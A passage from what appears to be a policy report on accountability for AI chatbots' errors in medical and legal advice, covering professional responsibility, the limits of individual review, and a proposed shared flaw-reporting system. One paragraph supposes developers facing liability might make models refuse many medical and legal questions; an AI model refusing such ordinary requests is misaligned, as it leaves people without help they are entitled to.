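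Professional regulators also hold the user responsible. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued guidance on supervision in June 2026. Its code of conduct already makes solicitors accountable for work they supervise, so a partner is accountable for a false citation that a trainee took from a chatbot. The code also requires solicitors to explain promptly to a client what went wrong if the client suffers a loss, and to report serious breaches of the rules to the regulator. A harmed client may therefore learn more through these duties than through any of the AI laws, but the developer may still not learn of the error.

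It makes sense to hold the professional responsible, because a doctor can examine the patient and a lawyer can look up the case, while the developer may not know that anyone is relying on the answer. Professionals can also lose their licences, and they usually have insurance to compensate the people they harm. If developers had to pay for every mistake instead, they might make their models refuse many medical and legal questions, including from people who have nobody else to ask.

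The first argument against requiring review is that it achieves little. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study failed to correct most of the assistant's errors. Requiring review doesn't give reviewers more time or make errors easier to see.

Individual reviewers also can't see patterns. Suppose 500 clinics each ask a model 200 questions a month, and one answer in 2,000 contains the same dangerous mistake. The model gives 50 such answers a month, but each clinic receives one only about every ten months. If a careful doctor corrects it each time, every clinic has done what the usage policy requires, but the model keeps making the mistake because nobody has compared cases across clinics.

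Making a professional responsible does not protect people who have no professional to review the model's answer, such as patients deciding at home whether to seek care and people who go to court without a lawyer.

The professional should probably remain responsible for each decision, since nobody else can check it against the facts of the case, but the developer should still be involved. A lawyer who deletes a fake case before filing has prevented the harm, but could still report the error to the developer if there were an easy and safe way to do so.

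### A shared system for reporting flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system for outside researchers and users who find flaws of many kinds in general-purpose models. The system has three parts.

The first is a standard report form that would record the system and version, what happened, and what someone else needs to reproduce it. Court records of fake citations usually lack these details.

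The second is protection for people who report in good faith. Developers' terms of service can forbid some kinds of testing, and a researcher who breaks them may lose an account or be threatened with legal action. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules, for example on protecting other people's data.

The third is a central body that passes each report to every developer it may affect. For example, three companies' chatbots drew on EY's withdrawn report on loyalty schemes, so a complaint to OpenAI alone would have left the other two products unchanged.

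Software security already works somewhat like this. A researcher who finds a vulnerability usually tells the software's maker privately and gives them time to fix it, often 90 days, before publishing. A public catalogue gives each known vulnerability a number so people can tell whether two reports describe the same one.

A model may give a wrong dose only occasionally, whereas a software vulnerability usually works every time under the right conditions. If the form required reporters to reproduce the error, the body that receives reports would lose many genuine ones. Secrecy is also less useful for wrong answers than for vulnerabilities. Publishing a vulnerability early can help criminals, but publishing that a chatbot gives the wrong limit for a painkiller mostly helps the people who take it.

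Drug side-effect reporting is a closer precedent for advice. Doctors and patients in the United States can tell the FDA about a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. Manufacturers must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days. Like users' complaints about chatbots, these reports can't show how common a problem is, but a cluster of them can prompt a proper study. The same approach would suit the 500 clinics, each with only one puzzling case. It would have to work faster for language models, though, because a developer may replace a model within months, while a drug stays the same for years.

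Two serious objections are the cost and the number of reports that would be duplicates, misunderstandings or complaints about correct answers that the user disliked. Suppose the central body receives 10,000 reports a month and spends 15 minutes on each. The work would take 2,500 hours a month, or about 16 full-time staff, and would find 200 serious errors if one report in 50 described one. Software could group the duplicates, and reviewers could start with the reports that describe an injury. But a plausible wrong answer may look minor to anyone without the right training, so the body would need doctors and lawyers as well as engineers. Small developers might also struggle to answer the reports it sent them.

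Confidentiality is a harder problem to solve with money. The most useful report contains the whole conversation, which may include a patient's history or a client's contract. Removing those details can also remove what caused the error. In the invented painkiller case, someone editing the report might well delete the user's remark about a friend as irrelevant and private, although it made the error far more likely. The reporter could write a fictional version of the conversation and check that it still produces the error, but a busy nurse is unlikely to do that.

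Developers may also fear that a report will be used against them in a lawsuit. The European Commission has tried to reduce that fear by making clear, according to act legal, that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. California and New York keep the reports secret instead. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but it would make a shared system much less useful, because a hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know which errors other hospitals have found. The body could publish the model version, the type of error and whether the developer has fixed it, while keeping the conversation private.
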